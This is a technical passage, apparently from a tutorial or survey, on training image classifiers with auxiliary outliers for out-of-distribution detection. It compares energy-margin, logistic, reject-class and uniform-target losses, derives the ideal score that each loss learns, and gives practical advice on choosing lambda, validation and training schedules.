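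Setting the bound for familiar inputs much too low can also interfere with classification. The in-distribution penalty raises each logit in proportion to its probability, whether or not the class is correct. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9, and the example's energy is 20 above $m_{in}$. The classification loss pushes the wrong logit down by 0.9 and the right one up by 0.9, while the weighted energy penalty pushes the wrong logit up by 3.6 and the right one up by 0.4. The wrong logit therefore rises by 2.7 and the right one by only 1.3, which makes the mistake worse. In this example, the gap between the logits starts to shrink only when the energy is within about 11 of the bound. This may also happen to some extent with well-chosen bounds, but it should last longer when the bound is far away.

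This might help explain some poor results with sound. In *On-site Noise Exposure technique for noise-robust machine fault classification*, Yi and Choi (2023) trained a network to recognise 13 conditions of a toy machine, using recordings of factory noise as outliers. They set the bounds to −25 and −7 and trained for 100 epochs. If the 13 logits start near zero, the energy starts at about −2.6 and each labelled recording has a weighted penalty of about 50, roughly twenty times its classification loss.

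Yi and Choi then tested the network with noise from factory environments that were absent from training, and measured the F1 score averaged over the 13 conditions and a noise category. For the toy car, the energy-margin loss did worse than a plain softmax classifier in nine of twelve tests, while uniform targets beat the plain classifier in eleven. For a toy train, the energy-margin loss beat the plain classifier in seven of twelve tests.

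The threshold is another plausible cause, and Yi and Choi do not blame the bounds. They chose the threshold using noise from the training environment and kept it for the new one. If the new noise had a different typical energy, the threshold could have been badly placed even if the loss had trained the classifier properly. Trying several bounds and resetting the threshold for each environment would help separate the two explanations.

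### Stricter bounds for common mistakes

The original loss gives every outlier the same bound. Choi and colleagues observe that a pre-trained network doesn't spread outliers evenly over its classes. In street scenes, for example, it may assign many unfamiliar objects to a few classes. Their balanced energy loss applies a stricter bound and a larger weight to outliers that resemble those classes.

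They first count how many auxiliary outliers the pre-trained network assigns to each class. They raise each class's share to a power $\gamma$ and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives a weight $P_j$ for class $j$. For an outlier $x'$, the score $Z(x')=\sum_j \hat p_j(x')P_j$ is high if the network assigns it to a class that attracts many outliers. The outlier penalty is

$$L_{out}(x')=Z(x')\,\max\left(0,\;m_{out}+\alpha Z(x')-E(x')\right)^2$$

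The paper prints the terms inside the hinge with the opposite sign, which would penalise outliers for having high energy. The signs in the version above match the loss's stated purpose.

Suppose three classes attract 60%, 30% and 10% of the outliers, with $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=5$ and $m_{out}=-5$. The (10, 0, 0) outlier has $Z=0.6$, so its bound rises to −2 and its penalty is 0.6 × 8², or 38.4. An outlier with logits (0, 0, 10) has $Z=0.1$, so its bound is −4.5 and its penalty is 3.0. The original loss gives both outliers a penalty of 25.

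Choi and colleagues report better detection than with the original energy loss on street scenes, on ordinary CIFAR and on versions of CIFAR in which some classes have far fewer images than others. The balancing is strong for street scenes, where $\gamma=3$ gives a class with twice as many outliers eight times the weight. On ordinary CIFAR-100, where $\gamma=0.025$, a class with a hundred times as many outliers gets only 12% more weight.

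In that case $Z$ is close to 0.01 for every outlier. The overall loss weight is still 0.1, but by the printed formula the penalty is roughly a hundredth of the original at the same energy, apart from a small change in the bound. Comparing this loss with the original on CIFAR-100 therefore mostly compares two outlier weights. A developer who wants to know whether balancing itself helps should also try the original loss with a smaller outlier weight.

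### A learned boundary

Logistic losses avoid choosing bounds by hand. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, describe the version used in VOS (Virtual Outlier Synthesis), a 2022 method by Du and colleagues. A learned function $\phi$ turns the energy into a new logit, and the loss treats familiar inputs and outliers as two classes:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim in}\left[-\log\sigma(\phi(E(x)))\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim out}\left[-\log\left(1-\sigma(\phi(E(x')))\right)\right],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

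The simplest useful choice is $\phi(E)=-E-b$, where $b$ is learned in training. An input with energy $-b$ then has a 50% estimated probability of being in-distribution. If we add this loss to the classification loss with equal weight, the total equals the reject-class loss with $b$ as the reject logit for every input, whereas an ordinary reject class computes a new logit for each input. This $b$ is a learned version of the constant that Matan and colleagues added to the softmax in 1990.

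The logistic loss pushes down the logits of extreme outliers less than the squared hinge does. The table shows the total downward push on an outlier's logits, assuming a bound of −5 and a weight of 0.1 for the hinge, and $b=14$ and a weight of 1 for the logistic loss.

| Outlier's energy | Squared hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| −14 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| −10 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| −5 | 0 | 0.0001 |

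One badly misplaced outlier can dominate a batch under the hinge loss, but not under the logistic loss. Once the boundary is at −14, the logistic loss has almost no effect on the (10, 0, 0) outlier, while the hinge loss keeps raising its energy until it reaches −5. The logistic loss also lets the energies drift, because shifting all of them and adjusting $b$ to match leaves the loss unchanged. This drift need not harm the final detector if the developer sets the threshold after training.

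### Returning to energy differences

Two later papers use differences in energy again, despite Liu and colleagues' trouble with a single margin. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object to fixed bounds on theoretical grounds. If energy defines a probability density $p(x)$, then

$$-\log p(x)=E(x)+\log C$$

where $C$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. It is the same for every input to a finished network, but it changes during fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues measured large fluctuations. Lowering a familiar input's energy therefore doesn't necessarily raise its density. Their energy-barrier loss uses the difference between two energies, so $\log C$ cancels:

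$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{E(x')-E(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The printed formula lacks the minus sign. With $\beta=1$, the loss is 0.69 when the energies are equal and 0.05 when the outlier's energy is 3 higher.

The objection is correct if the aim is to estimate a density. But a detector only needs to rank inputs and apply a threshold, and $\log C$ affects neither once the network is trained. Fixed bounds can therefore work without a density interpretation, and they keep the energies from drifting.

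Wu and colleagues compared the losses on ResNet-18, using rotated, blurred and otherwise altered training images in place of real outliers. They averaged results over three runs and six test sets. Replacing fixed bounds with the energy difference lowered FPR95 only from 15.6% to 15.3% on CIFAR-10, but from 49.8% to 39.3% on CIFAR-100. The fixed bounds were −25 and −7, and a different pair might have narrowed the gap on CIFAR-100. On the closest test set, CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-100 network, the new loss raised FPR95 from 63.4% to 69.9%. The energy score without fine-tuning gave 59.2%.

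Karzanov and Detyniecki prefer their own loss to the logistic one. It is a hinge on the difference, with a margin that adapts to each batch. The margin is the distance between the 50th and 95th percentiles of the familiar inputs' scores. If the median energy is −20 and the 95th percentile is −14, an outlier's energy has to exceed a familiar input's by 6. The margin adjusts to the scale of the logits but doesn't fix their level. It also shrinks as the familiar inputs' energies become more alike. Anyone implementing the loss should check the sign, because the printed score is high for familiar inputs, while the loss requires one that is high for outliers.

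They tested this hinge and the logistic loss on the same synthetic outliers. On CIFAR-10, the hinge had a higher average AUROC (90.8% against 88.3%) but a slightly worse FPR95 (43.3% against 41.6%). On CIFAR-100 it was worse on both measures, with an FPR95 of 72.5% compared with 67.3%.

The hinge looked much better than the logistic loss on digits whose colours differed from those in training, with an AUROC of 99.5% compared with 93.2%. But when Karzanov and Detyniecki repeated their method with five random seeds, its AUROC averaged 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

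## What score each loss learns

A reject probability of 0.1, an energy of −21 and a maximum softmax probability of 0.46 are hard to compare because they are on different scales. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore work out what each score would be if training succeeded perfectly, and whether those ideal scores rank inputs the same way.

### When two scores count as the same

Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every pair of in-distribution and outlier distributions. They prove that two scores are equivalent exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. A strictly increasing function keeps the inputs in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the other direction, suppose the in-distribution contains only the input $a$ and the outlier distribution only the input $b$. The AUROC is then 1 if $a$ scores higher, 0.5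 if they tie and 0 if $b$ scores higher. Two scores that have the same AUROC for every such pair must therefore put all inputs in the same order.

For example, let $R=p(x|i)/p(x|o)$ be the density ratio. Dividing the formula for $p(i|x)$ through by $p(x|o)$ gives

$$p(i|x)=\frac{R}{R+p(o)/p(i)}$$

This increases with $R$, so the density ratio and $p(i|x)$ are equivalent scores, whatever the share of outliers in the pool. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) uses the same fact for statistical tests that depend only on ranks, where any continuous, increasing function of the ideal density ratio leads to the same inference.

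If the outliers are uniform noise, $p(x|o)$ is the same everywhere and $R$ is proportional to the density $p(x|i)$. A model that estimates the density of photographs, without seeing any outliers, therefore has the same ideal score as a detector trained to tell photographs from noise. A detector can be trained to do this without learning much about unfamiliar photographs. Bitterwolf and colleagues think this helps explain why density models are often poor at OOD detection.

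### The reject class: s1 and s2

We can find the ideal outputs by assuming that the network can produce any output at each input, regardless of its outputs at other inputs. Minimizing the average loss then becomes a separate problem for each input. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* derives its optimal abstention rule in the same way.

For now, let $\lambda=1$ and let the pool contain equal shares of in-distribution inputs and outliers. At input $x$, a fraction $p(i|x)$ of the training examples are in-distribution, and a fraction $p(k|x,i)$ of those have label $k$. The remaining $1-p(i|x)$ are outliers. With a reject class, the average loss at $x$ is

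$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)\log\hat p_k(x)-(1-p(i|x))\log\hat p_{K+1}(x)$$

This has the form $-\sum_j a_j\log\hat p_j$, where the weights $a_j$ add up to 1. The outputs also have to add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't lower the loss, so the ratio $a_j/\hat p_j$ has to be the same for every output. Since both sets of numbers sum to 1, the ratio is 1 and $\hat p_j=a_j$. The ideal outputs are therefore

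$$\hat p_k=p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\hat p_{K+1}=1-p(i|x)$$

Let $m=\max_k p(k|x,i)$, the top class probability given that the input is in-distribution. The two natural scores for a reject-class network become

$$s_1(x)=1-\hat p_{K+1}(x)=p(i|x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2(x)=\max_{k\le K}\hat p_k(x)=p(i|x)\,m$$

$s_1$ depends only on whether $x$ looks in-distribution. $s_2$ is the probability that $x$ is in-distribution and the top class is correct, so it also depends on how clearly $x$ belongs to one class. A network with a separate in-or-out output learns $p(i|x)$ and $p(k|x,i)$ directly, so a developer can use $p(i|x)$ as $s_1$ or multiply it by the top class's probability, $m$, to get $s_2$.

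### Uniform targets: s3

With uniform targets, each outlier at $x$ counts as $1/K$ of an example of every class. Collecting the terms for class $k$ gives an average loss of

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)+\frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}\right]\log\hat p_k(x)$$

The brackets again add up to 1, so the ideal output for each class is its bracket. The maximum softmax probability is then

$$s_3(x)=p(i|x)\left(m-\frac{1}{K}\right)+\frac{1}{K}$$

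In this solution, the gap between two class probabilities is $p(i|x)$ times the true gap. For an ideal network, this factor gives the exact size of the shrinkage that Wan and colleagues describe. The gaps are unchanged when $p(i|x)=1$ and halved when $p(i|x)=0.5$. If the network fits perfectly, outlier training therefore lowers confidence on familiar inputs only where the auxiliary outliers overlap with them.

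$s_3$ looks much like $s_2$, but

$$s_3(x)=s_2(x)+\frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

The extra term is larger for inputs that are more likely to be outliers, so it can change the order. The term also means a developer can't recover $p(i|x)$ from the output. With ten classes, a top probability of 0.496 could come from an input that is certainly in-distribution and has $m=0.496$, or from one with $m=1$ and $p(i|x)=0.44$. However, a developer can compute $s_3$ from a reject-class network by adding $1/K$ of the reject probability to the largest known-class output.

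### Energy: s1 on another scale

Training with the energy-margin loss can minimise the classification loss and the energy penalties independently. The classification loss is minimised at $\hat p_k=p(k|x,i)$, and adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy without changing $\hat p_k$.

Below $m_{in}$ only the outlier penalty applies, and it pushes the energy up. Above $m_{out}$ only the in-distribution penalty applies, and it pushes the energy down. The minimum therefore lies between the bounds, where the average penalty is

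$$p(i|x)\,(E-m_{in})^2+(1-p(i|x))\,(m_{out}-E)^2$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $E=p(i|x)\,m_{in}+(1-p(i|x))\,m_{out}$, a weighted average of the two bounds. As a score that is higher for familiar inputs, this is

$$-E(x)=p(i|x)\,(m_{out}-m_{in})-m_{out}$$

Because $m_{out}$ is greater than $m_{in}$, this is an increasing function of $p(i|x)$, so it is equivalent to $s_1$. Changing the bounds stretches or shifts the ideal scores without reordering them. When $p(i|x)$ is exactly 0 or 1, any energy on the correct side of the relevant bound is ideal.

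The ideal class probabilities in this network contain no information about outliers, so a developer who trained with the energy-margin loss and then scored inputs by maximum softmax probability would rank them by $m$ alone.

Their theorem is about the two-bound loss, but similar steps work for its variants. For the logistic energy loss with a learned offset $b$, the ideal score is

$$-E(x)=b+\log\frac{p(i|x)}{1-p(i|x)}$$

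The energy-difference loss of Wu and colleagues compares one familiar input with one outlier. In a pair of inputs $a$ and $b$, the familiar one is $a$ with frequency proportional to $p(a|i)\,p(b|o)$ and $b$ with frequency proportional to $p(b|i)\,p(a|o)$. The logistic loss makes the energy gap match the log of the ratio of these frequencies. With $\beta=1$, this gives $-E(x)=\log R(x)$ plus a constant that the loss does not determine. Both variants also rank inputs as $s_1$ does, so if one of them detects outliers better than the original energy loss, its training either came closer to the ideal or departed from it in a helpful way.

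### Two inputs in different orders

A ten-class network receives two inputs. Input A is probably in-distribution, with $p(i|x)=0.9$, but its class is ambiguous, with $m=0.5$. Input B is slightly more likely than not to be an outlier, with $p(i|x)=0.46$, but if it is in-distribution, its class is almost certain, with $m=0.96$. The energy column uses bounds of −23 and −5, which Liu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10.

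| Input | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.460 | 21.2 |
| B | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.496 | 13.3 |

$s_1$ and the negative energy are much higher for A than for B. $s_2$ is slightly higher for A, and $s_3$ is higher for B. With a threshold of 0.48, the uniform-target network would accept B, which is probably an outlier, and reject A, which is probably not.

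Bitterwolf and colleagues describe $s_3$ as putting more emphasis on the classifier than $s_2$ does. For example, to tie with A under $s_1$, an input with $m=0.96$ needs a $p(i|x)$ of 0.9, the same as A's, but it needs only 0.469 under $s_2$ and 0.419 under $s_3$.

The difference between $s_2$ and $s_3$ shrinks as the number of classes grows, because the extra term is never more than $1/K$. If A and B keep the same $p(i|x)$ and $m$, $s_3$ ranks B first with up to 52 classes and A first with 53 or more. With a thousand classes, $s_2$ and $s_3$ would rank two inputs differently only if the inputs' scores were very close.

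### The coin and the poker chip

The uniform-target loss can do worse than reverse A and B, which have similar values of $s_3$. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case where it fails completely. A classifier has to identify which country issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. Each country has its own design on the national side, but the common side is the same everywhere. For each country, half of the training photographs show the national side and half show the common side. The auxiliary outliers are photographs of poker chips, which are easy to tell apart from euro coins.

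Suppose there are 20 countries. The common side is certainly in-distribution, so $p(i|x)=1$, but it gives no clue to the country, so $m=1/20$. For a poker chip, $p(i|x)=0$. The ideal scores are:

| Photograph | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| National side | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common side | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Poker chip | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The uniform-target network gives the common side and the chip identical class probabilities, so no score based on those probabilities can separate them. On a common side, the classification loss averaged over the 20 equally common labels has gradient $\hat p_k-1/20$ with respect to logit $k$. The uniform-target loss has the same gradient on a chip, so the energies may still differ by chance, but the loss does not train them to differ.

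A classifier that never trained on outliers fails in a similar way in Narasimhan and colleagues' example, where all the known classes are equally likely. The coin case is more surprising because its training set contains poker chips, which even an ordinary in-or-out detector could easily learn to recognise.

A reject class separates the coin from the chip because it gives the chip's probability to a different output. The energy-margin loss also separates them, because its ideal energy is −23 or below for either side of the coin and −5 or above for the chip.

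$s_2$ has a narrower margin than $s_1$ here. A chip with a reject probability of 0.99 has an $s_2$ of at most 0.01, well below the common side's 0.05. But with a thousand equally likely classes, a fully ambiguous familiar input would score only 0.001, and the same chip could score higher if it resembled one class in particular. Bitterwolf and colleagues still recommend $s_2$ as the safest choice when little is known about future outliers. Because $s_2$ uses the classifier, it depends less on the particular outliers in training. They leave open whether $s_2$ is fundamentally worse than $s_3$ in some situations.

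### What λ means

So far $\lambda$ has been 1. When training averages the labelled examples and the outliers separately, the outlier loss at $x$ has weight $\lambda\,p(x|o)$ and the classification loss has weight $p(x|i)$. Dividing by their sum gives the same derivations as before, but with

$$p(i|x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda\,p(x|o)/p(x|i)}$$

This is the formula for a pool with $\lambda$ outliers for every in-distribution input, so $\lambda$ acts as an assumed outlier-to-inlier ratio in the uniform-target and reject-class losses. At $\lambda=0.5$, the network learns the probabilities that would be correct if there were one outlier for every two in-distribution inputs.

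The earlier truck example fits this. The network could not distinguish a kind of outlier from a truck, so the density ratio was 1 and $p(i|x)$ was $1/(1+\lambda)$. With ten classes and $m=1$, $s_3$ is 0.70 at $\lambda=0.5$ and 0.40 at $\lambda=2$, the same values at which the gradients cancelled.

Changing $\lambda$ can reorder inputs under $s_2$ and $s_3$, but not under $s_1$. The next table keeps the densities and class probabilities of A and B fixed and changes only $\lambda$.

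| $\lambda$ | $s_1$: A, B | $s_2$: A, B | $s_3$: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.947, 0.630 | 0.474, 0.605 | 0.479, 0.642 |
| 1 | 0.900, 0.460 | 0.450, 0.442 | 0.460, 0.496 |
| 2 | 0.818, 0.299 | 0.409, 0.287 | 0.427, 0.357 |

When the loss implies that outliers are rare, B is more likely to be familiar and its clear class ranks it above A under both $s_2$ and $s_3$, but A ranks higher under every score when the loss implies that outliers are common. A developer who compares a uniform-target network at $\lambda=0.5$ with a reject-class network at $\lambda=1$ is therefore changing both the loss and the assumed frequency of outliers.

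With a reject class, the developer can change the assumed $\lambda$ after training. If the network gives B a reject probability of 0.54 at $\lambda=1$, the odds of an outlier are 0.54 to 0.46, or 1.17. Halving $\lambda$ halves the odds to 0.59, which lowers the reject probability to 0.37, and the known-class probabilities scale up so that the total stays 1. With a uniform-target network, the developer would have to retrain, because $p(i|x)$ cannot be recovered from the outputs.

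In the energy-margin loss, $\lambda$ multiplies the penalties on both familiar inputs and outliers, so it cancels out of the ideal energy, and $p(i|x)$ in the energy formula always assumes equal shares of the two groups. The weight of 0.1 used by Liu and colleagues only balances the energy penalties against classification, which matters when a real network can't satisfy both. It doesn't mean that they expected one outlier for every ten familiar inputs. Changing the assumed ratio would require a separate weight on the outlier penalty, which would move the ideal energies closer to one bound or the other but wouldn't change their order.

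### The objectosphere loss

The theory covers the entropic open-set loss, because its outlier term is the uniform-target loss. The ideal solution for this loss is $s_3$ when the score is the maximum softmax probability. The theory does not cover the objectosphere loss. Dhamija and colleagues aimed to lower the known-class probabilities of outliers instead of estimating the probability that an input is unknown, and their theorems describe the minimum only for an input that is certainly an outlier.

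The length penalties are simple enough to solve by themselves. If $r$ is the length of the feature vector at $x$, they average

$$\lambda\left[p(i|x)\max(\xi-r,0)^2+(1-p(i|x))\,r^2\right]$$

This is smallest at $r=\xi\,p(i|x)$. With $\xi=50$, the ideal feature lengths for A and B would be 45 and 23. If nothing else affected the features, their length would rank inputs in the same order as $s_1$. As in the energy loss, $\lambda$ cancels out because it multiplies both penalties.

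But the feature vector also determines the logits, so its length can't always be set independently of the class probabilities, as the common level of the logits can. A photograph of a coin's common side should produce equal class probabilities and a feature vector of length $\xi$. A network with many more features than classes can produce both, because a long vector can point in a direction that changes no logit. Dhamija and colleagues' digit network has only two features and no biases, so normally only the zero vector gives equal logits. The two parts of the loss then conflict, and the result lies between their separate solutions.

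In the most favourable case, the softmax would learn $s_3$ and the length would learn $\xi\,p(i|x)$. Multiplying them, as Dhamija and colleagues suggest, would give 20.7 for A and 11.4 for B, and separate the coin from the poker chip. This is a reason to expect the scaled score to add information, and it fits the better results they got on photographs with scaling. But it doesn't show that a trained network reaches this solution, or that its softmax probabilities alone still rank inputs by $s_3$.

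The altered penalty used by van den Bergh and colleagues has a different solution. It replaces the in-distribution term with $\max(\xi-r^2,0)$, and for $r^2$ up to $\xi$ the average is

$$\lambda\left[p(i|x)\,\xi+(1-2p(i|x))\,r^2\right]$$

The best squared length is $\xi$ if $p(i|x)$ is above 0.5 and zero if it is below 0.5. The penalty would therefore sort inputs into just two groups, and an input with $p(i|x)=0.51$ would get the same length as one with 0.99.

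### Real networks and new outliers

A real network's outputs for different inputs are not independent, it learns from finite data, and its architecture favours some functions over others. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that convergence to the ideal can be arbitrarily slow. Whether two losses have the same ideal score therefore doesn't determine whether they produce similar detectors. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments with matched training, most differences between methods were small.

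Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a separate in-or-out output trained with equal weight on both groups. If the average in-or-out loss is $\varepsilon$ above the lowest possible value, the average error in the estimate of $p(i|x)$ is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$. An excess loss of 0.02 guarantees an average error of at most 0.1, and guaranteeing 0.01 requires an excess of 0.0002. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, so a developer can't read the error off a training curve. Errors on rare inputs can also be large, because the bound only limits the average over the training mixture.

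Contaminated outliers change the ideal itself. If a share $c$ of the auxiliary outliers are really in-distribution, the network learns the ratio of in-distribution density to that of a mixture, and the ideal becomes

$$p(i|x)=\frac{1}{1+\lambda\left[c+(1-c)\,p(x|o)/p(x|i)\right]}$$

This still falls as the true outlier ratio rises, so neither $s_1$ nor the energy changes the order of any inputs. However, with $\lambda=1$ and one outlier in ten mislabelled, $s_2$ becomes 0.417 for A and 0.445 for B, which reverses their order. Narasimhan and colleagues correct for this with a small set of inputs that are certainly in-distribution. The true outlier ratio is zero on those inputs, so the network's ratio for them is an estimate of $c$, which they subtract from the other estimates.

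The derivations also hold only for the outliers used in training. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) notes that these outliers generally differ a lot from the ones a system encounters in use. Where the auxiliary outliers and the in-distribution both have zero density, $p(i|x)$ is undefined, and the loss does not constrain the network's output. If poker chips were the only outliers used to train the euro classifier, none of these formulas determines its score for a photograph of a button.

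## Running the training and noticing when it goes wrong

The ideal scores depend on which outliers the network trains on and how well it fits them. A developer prepares the outliers, draws them alongside labelled examples, adds the two loss terms, and trains for a set number of epochs. The developer then compares settings using outliers the network has never trained on.

### Preparing and pairing the data

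Many published settings come from experiments with 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators later withdrew because it contains offensive pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used about 8.9 million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich provide a cleaned set of 300,000 Tiny Images in their public code repository, *outlier exposure*. They removed images of the CIFAR classes, which would teach the network to reject images it should classify, and images of the Places and LSUN classes, which appear in the usual tests.

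Each training step draws one batch of labelled images and one of outliers. Liu et al. and Bitterwolf et al. used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers. For the larger Places365 photographs, Hendrycks et al. used 512 outliers per step. An epoch ends when the labelled data runs out, so with CIFAR's 50,000 images and batches of 128, it takes 391 steps and uses about 100,000 outliers. Ten epochs of fine-tuning use about a million outliers, little more than 1% of Tiny Images.

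In-distribution examples and outliers should normally go through the network in the same batch, because many image networks rescale their internal activations using averages over the current batch. If outliers are in a separate batch, the network can fit them using averages that won't be available when a single outlier arrives at test time.

### One average or two

As mentioned earlier, some code takes one average over all the inputs instead of averaging the two losses separately. Suppose a batch has $n$ labelled examples and $m$ outliers, and each outlier has a weight of $\alpha$:

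$$\frac{1}{n+m}\left[\sum_{in}L_{class}+\alpha\sum_{out}L_{out}\right]=\frac{n}{n+m}\left[\bar L_{class}+\alpha\,\frac{m}{n}\,\bar L_{out}\right]$$

Here the bars mark separate averages, so the effective $\lambda$ is $\alpha m/n$. The open-source library pytorch-ood averages this way in *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.oe*, with a default $\alpha$ of 0.5. With 128 labelled images and 256 outliers, the effective $\lambda$ is 1.0, twice the value Hendrycks and colleagues used for images. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 would bring it down to 0.5. The factor in front also shrinks the whole loss to a third, which has an effect similar to lowering the learning rate.

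The mismatch is larger in pytorch-ood's *Outlier Exposure* example, which shuffles CIFAR-10 and 300,000 outliers into one dataset and draws batches of 64. On average, a batch has about nine labelled images and 55 outliers. With the default $\alpha$, the effective $\lambda$ would be 3.

The library's documentation also gives the uniform-target loss with the wrong sign and without dividing the sum of the logits by the number of classes. The code is correct, so copying it is safer than copying the formula.

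### Choosing λ

In theory, $\lambda$ acts as an assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested its effect in practice by training networks from scratch at five values of $\lambda$, with OpenImages as the outliers. They scored all the networks with $s_3$, the score that uniform targets ideally produce. The table gives FPR95 averaged over test sets from other sources. "In-or-out" means the classifier combined with a separate in-or-out output.

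| $\lambda$ | CIFAR-10, uniform targets | CIFAR-10, reject class | CIFAR-10, in-or-out | CIFAR-100, uniform targets | CIFAR-100, reject class | CIFAR-100, in-or-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3% | 16.2% | 16.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% | 58.5% |
| 0.25 | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 46.4% | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| 0.5 | 16.0% | 15.1% | 16.0% | 36.4% | 36.1% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 16.6% | 16.1% | 35.0% | 33.4% | 33.1% |
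| 2 | 16.0% | 17.5% | 17.0% | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

The choice of $\lambda$ hardly matters on CIFAR-10, but a small value looks much worse on CIFAR-100, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend 1 as a default. They trained one network per setting but repeated the $\lambda=1$ runs with five random seeds. The standard deviations on CIFAR-100 were 0.8 points for uniform targets, 2.2 for the reject class and 0.6 for the in-or-out output, so chance is unlikely to explain the large differences.

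The averages are also misleading because a few test sets can account for most of the change. With uniform targets on CIFAR-100, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered average FPR95 by 17.3 points, but about four fifths of that came from two kinds of computer-generated noise, and most of the rest came from house numbers. FPR95 got slightly worse on CIFAR-10 images (82.4% to 84.6%) and on Tiny Images (75.6% to 77.4%). Someone who expects unfamiliar photographs rather than noise has little reason to prefer the larger value.

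Accuracy doesn't settle the choice either, because it stayed between 95.1% and 95.4% for all the CIFAR-10 networks in the table and between 76.6% and 77.6% for the CIFAR-100 networks.

These results don't carry over to the energy-margin and objectosphere losses, which need their own searches.

### From scratch or by fine-tuning

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and followed a cosine curve down towards zero. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned briefly, starting at 0.001 for CIFAR and 0.0001 for Places365. Fine-tuning should start at a low rate because the network already classifies well, and large steps could undo that.

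The fairest comparison between training from scratch and fine-tuning a trained classifier used uniform targets, and Hendrycks and colleagues got better results from scratch. Reject classes have worked both ways: Bitterwolf and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, while Mohseni and colleagues added theirs to a trained classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the separate in-or-out output from scratch, as Dhamija and colleagues did their digit networks with the entropic and objectosphere losses.

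The energy-margin loss is mostly a fine-tuning method. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for 10 epochs, and so did Bitterwolf and colleagues, although according to the caption to their main results, nearly all the methods shared one schedule. Yi and Choi's poor results after 100 epochs may have had other causes. For now, developers using this loss should probably start with a trained classifier.

### Selecting settings without the test outliers

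Holding back a random tenth of the auxiliary outliers isn't enough for validation, because they share every peculiarity of the ones used in training. In the $\lambda$ experiment with uniform targets on CIFAR-10, raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2 lowered FPR95 on held-out OpenImages photographs from 12.6% to 1.7%, but raised it on CIFAR-100 images from 48.4% to 56.0%. Choosing $\lambda$ by the OpenImages results would give the worst of the five settings for CIFAR-100. With the other two losses, FPR95 was also lower on OpenImages and higher on CIFAR-100 at the largest $\lambda$ than at the smallest.

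It is better to hold out whole classes, as Dhamija and colleagues recommend, or a whole source. This need not reduce detection much. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises as the detector finds more outliers with fewer false alarms. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. A developer with 100 outlier classes could therefore keep 50 for validation, choose the settings, and then retrain on all 100.

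If no outliers can be spared for validation, corrupted task images can be used instead. Hendrycks and colleagues used images with speckles, shifted colour channels and inverted colours, as well as the noise, shuffled patches and blended photographs mentioned earlier. Such a validation set may favour settings that are good at detecting noise, so at least one source of real outliers is worth adding.

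For each setting, the developer should record FPR95 on every held-out source separately, along with overall accuracy, accuracy by class, and calibration error on held-out task data. It helps to decide first on the largest acceptable drop in accuracy. The developer can then pick the setting with the best detection among those within that limit, provided calibration hasn't worsened too much for the intended use. After making this choice, the developer should evaluate the chosen setting once on the test outliers.

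The same records show how long to train. If the learning rate falls on a cosine curve, it is still fairly high halfway through a run, so poor scores at that point may be temporary. Comparing finished runs of 5, 10 and 20 epochs is therefore more reliable than stopping a long run early. If the longer run doesn't improve detection on the held-out sources, the shorter one is enough, even if its outlier loss is still falling.

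### Outliers that are too easy

In the failure that is easiest to mistake for success, the outlier loss quickly approaches its minimum and the network rejects nearly every held-out image from the source of its training outliers, but it accepts outliers from other sources as often as it did before training on outliers.

When Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to images and used the results as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. With text, detection was significantly weaker unless they first processed the outlier sentences to look more like the task data. Otherwise the network could use superficial cues to tell the two apart.

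For images, how a file was shrunk could be such a cue. Keeping every tenth pixel leaves jagged edges, while averaging blocks of pixels leaves smooth ones, and a network can learn the difference without using the subject of the image. Augmentation can cause the same problem if a developer pads and randomly crops only the labelled images, because the network can then recognise them by their black borders.

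Bitterwolf and colleagues' main results may contain an example. The table gives FPR95 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with OpenImages. The first two use the maximum softmax probability as the score, and the third uses the reject probability.

| Test outliers | Ordinary training | Uniform targets | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages, held-out images | 63.7% | 3.5% | 0.05% |
| LSUN classrooms, resized | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
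| 80 Million Tiny Images | 53.4% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |

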